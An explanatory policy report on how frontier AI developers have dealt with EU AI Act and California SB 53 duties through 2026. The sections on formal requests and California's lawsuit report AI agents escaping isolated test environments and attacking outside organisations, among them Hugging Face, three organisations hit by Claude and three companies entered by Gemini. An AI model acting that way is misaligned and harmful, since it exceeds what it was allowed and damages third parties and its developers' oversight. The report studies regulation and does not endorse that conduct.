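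The premium that buyers in China pay for smuggled chips is another way to check whether Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips. If they have, some will turn to smugglers, and the premium should rise unless the supply of smuggled or Chinese-made chips also grows. If the premium stays the same and Chinese developers keep releasing models that need more computing power than they are known to own, they are probably still renting.

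## How AI developers have behaved under disclosure and safety rules

Frontier developers, unlike many chip brokers, are within easy reach of their regulators. They have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025 and under California's SB 53 since January 2026. No fine under either law had become public by early December 2026. The record so far is short and consists of cooperation, missing paperwork, disputed breaches and a lot of lobbying.

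### The European code of practice

The AI Act's voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to meet their legal duties. Companies that don't sign must show that they meet those duties some other way. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which found no Chinese companies on the early list.

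The Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign, while those that don't can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A developer that did not intend to comply fully would therefore also have a reason to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of compliance. Meta's refusal to sign is lawful, and the company should face closer scrutiny if the Commission keeps its word.

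The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. During the first year, the AI Office received information from them and held compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred first step. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes this supervision as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether developers changed anything as a result.

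### Formal requests and missing paperwork

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wanted some leading developers to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. The office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

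More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published very little or nothing. Virkkunen said the office had written to developers that hadn't published the summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. Some may not have been late, since models released before August 2025 generally have another year to comply. For newer models, a missing summary is a breach but not evasion, because anyone can see that it is missing.

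Some of the omissions could be deliberate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally ignore a disclosure rule if an honest answer would expose it to greater liability under copyright or privacy law. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for ignoring a formal request or giving misleading information, the same maximum as for breaking the main duties. But a developer might still withhold a damaging answer if it expected copyright claims to cost more than the fine, or thought that the Commission wouldn't find out.

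Accidents put the act to a more serious test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

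Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may not have broken the act, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act extends that far.

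Four months without a fine is not evidence of leniency. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act cases within months of the law taking effect for large platforms, but Christoph points out that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year.

### Alleged breaches in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the new model in that category, and the Midas Project said the company released it without them.

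OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. The company said it was confident it had complied, but called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

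The allegation against OpenAI remains unproven. OpenAI complied if its reading of the rule is right, and otherwise it broke the rule publicly. German banks kept their capital requirements low by choosing how to estimate their own risk. OpenAI had even more control because it wrote the rule, ran the test and interpreted both. SB 53 gives every large developer the same control.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, using its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that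 the suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order and the loss of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the rest, and some could have been trivial. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

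Other developers have reported similar incidents themselves. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's announcement that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The 1972 model of tax evasion predicts less disclosure than this. But unlike incidents that stay inside a laboratory, each of these had an outside victim who could have gone public first, much as a bank can report an account that its owner leaves off a tax return.

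### Rewriting the commitments

SB 53 holds each developer to its own framework, so a developer can lawfully loosen its obligations by editing that framework. California requires the developer to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code requires a changelog.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested whether readers could learn what had changed in a developer's framework from the developer's own account of the revision. He collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger, or whether the text said "must" or "may". Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. For 64 percent of the material changes in those eight, readers couldn't identify the change and its direction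 from the explanation. The figure falls to 30 percent if it is enough for the explanation to mention the general kind of commitment affected.

Three-quarters of the changes developers made to their existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not point out 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had also dropped the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

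Anthropic published marked-up copies, which show every edit, for five of its seven revisions. It didn't publish one for the largest revision, and readers couldn't identify 58 of that revision's 86 material changes from Anthropic's explanation. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The last came in June 2026, after California began requiring developers to publish a justification for material modifications. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of a breach, and the law doesn't define a material modification, but the attorney general could reasonably ask about the missing explanation.

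These percentages depend on many judgement calls. AI models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements himself. The coders agreed well on whether commitments had become weaker, but less well on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. Zhu makes no claim about developers' motives. A company may drop a commitment because it proved useless, and staff who write a changelog may simply remember the additions they worked on.

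### Transparency scores

Developers have become less open about training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

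Part of the decline may come from changes in the index, which added new questions in 2025 and assessed some companies for the first time. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a clearer case. It disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025. That run was far below every legal threshold for the strictest duties, so avoiding those duties is an unlikely motive. Competition is a more plausible one, since a rival can learn a lot about a model's cost from its compute.

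Companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises too. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score the public disclosures of 16 companies, including one that signed later. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

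A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company with excellent security might not disclose the details, to avoid helping thieves. The scores are therefore a better measure of whether outsiders can check the commitments than of whether companies kept them. Anyone judging the White House accord of September 2026 from public documents will face the same problem.

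### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can delay some duties by using a model internally and not releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use very capable models this way to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. The three main laws treat such models differently:

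| | Duties before release | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission on learning that a model in development will cross the threshold; code signatories also report privately on risks | Exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market |
| California SB 53 | Cover internal use in the safety framework; send regular summaries of its risks to the state's emergency office | The public transparency report is due only at release |
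| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Send risk summaries every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | The developer assesses its own risks, as in California |

California's SB 53 is better on internal deployment than its modest fines might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that developers' frameworks under the law have to cover internal deployment, and the law firm O'Melveny says large developers must report their assessments of the catastrophic risks from it. But a developer on a three-month schedule could use a new model for almost three months before reporting on it. Developers also submit these reports to the state privately, so the watchdogs who compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework couldn't do the same for an internal model.

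A developer may keep a model internal for reasons other than avoiding the rules. It may still be testing the model, find it too expensive to offer, or think it too dangerous to release. Keeping a model internal to avoid the rules would also mean giving up subscription revenue. That makes more sense if the model is valuable mainly for building the next one, which is also the use that regulators most need to know about. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose an internal model's capabilities, what staff use it for, the safeguards around it and who is responsible for it. Some of this information could go only to regulators, to protect trade secrets and security.

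The other lawful way to avoid release duties in Europe is to withhold a model there. In 2024, Meta said it wouldn't offer its new models that handle both images and text in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its Llama 3.2 licence denied the rights to those models to people and companies based in the EU. But Meta's main dispute at the time was over data-protection law and its use of Europeans' posts for training. That same year it released Llama 3.1 in Europe, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the AI Act's threshold, so privacy rules explain Meta's choices better than the threshold does.

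### xAI's gas turbines

Data centres also have to follow environmental law, and xAI became involved in a dispute over an air pollution permit. In 2024 it opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply enough electricity, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. A large permanent source of air pollution normally needs a permit before it operates. xAI said it was following the law, and the county health department accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year.

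The Southern Environmental Law Center, representing the civil-rights group NAACP, argued that no such exemption applied to turbines of that size. It counted 35 on the site in 2025, and thermal images showed that most were hot. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15. xAI then used turbines at a second site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator also treated temporary units as exempt. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency finalised new rules for turbines. The project's opponents read these rules as ruling out the exemption.

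Since the local regulators agreed with xAI, this is closer to an aggressive use of an exemption than to evasion, though a court could still find that the turbines were illegal. xAI had the electricity during the dispute. An AI developer might likewise finish a training run before anyone decides whether an exemption covers it. The turbines were easy to find, which fits the argument that physical infrastructure is harder to hide than money.

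### Lobbying and lawsuits

Developers have put far more visible effort into changing rules than into hiding breaches. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national policy over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

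Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and the 2026 drafts have not become law either. The November 2026 election results are a poor measure of what the campaign money bought, because a legislator who fears being targeted next may soften a bill before anyone votes on it.

Litigation has produced clearer results. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also challenged Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. In April 2026, a judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law while xAI's request for an injunction was pending.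 The state replaced it with a much narrower version in May, and enforcement was still on hold in June (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A state working group had proposed the narrower text in March, before the judge's order, so the lawsuit wasn't the only cause.

All of this is legal, and some of it may improve the law. A company is entitled to argue that a rule exposes its trade secrets. But a successful lawsuit or amendment removes a duty for every developer, whereas a developer that secretly breaks a rule avoids only its own duty.

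### Developers who ask for limits

The Next Web reports that OpenAI, which once fought California's law, now wants the state to strengthen it. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would not ask for more of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported a slowdown.

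Competition can explain part of this without assuming bad faith. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but a limit on every developer would hurt it much less. An executive could therefore sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to observe it alone. Less flattering explanations are that large companies can afford compliance better than small ones, or that they hope to prevent stricter rules. It is also easy to support a limit in an essay before anyone has drafted the actual rule.

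OpenAI's request is more convincing than a general call for caution because it concerns a law that already binds the company. A developer's support for a specific rule that let outsiders check its own unreleased models would be the most convincing evidence. But while OpenAI asks California for a tougher law, its president is helping to fund a campaign against separate state rules.

### Which cases become public

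Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026. The best-known alleged violation, involving GPT-5.3-Codex, is disputed. As with chip smuggling, nobody has measured what share of violations is detected, so a single allegation doesn't show whether there have been no breaches, one or many.

The cases are also a biased sample. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because the company had published both a fairly specific framework and a detailed safety report on the model. If a developer's framework is vague, watchdogs have nothing to compare the report against. California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own reports and on what the company told investigators. The most open developers may therefore look the worst, just as the richest taxpayers looked the most honest in the IRS's random audits. OpenAI is also the best-known AI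 company, so accusations against it are more newsworthy.

Compliance is even less visible. It makes no news when a risk summary reaches California's Office of Emergency Services on time, or when a regulator persuades a developer to fix something during a compliance dialogue. Some breaches may never be recorded, because the AI Act lets the Commission accept binding promises from a developer and close the case without deciding whether the developer broke the law. Regulators could correct much of this by publishing how many reports were due each year, how many were late or incomplete, and how many requests each developer answered in full.
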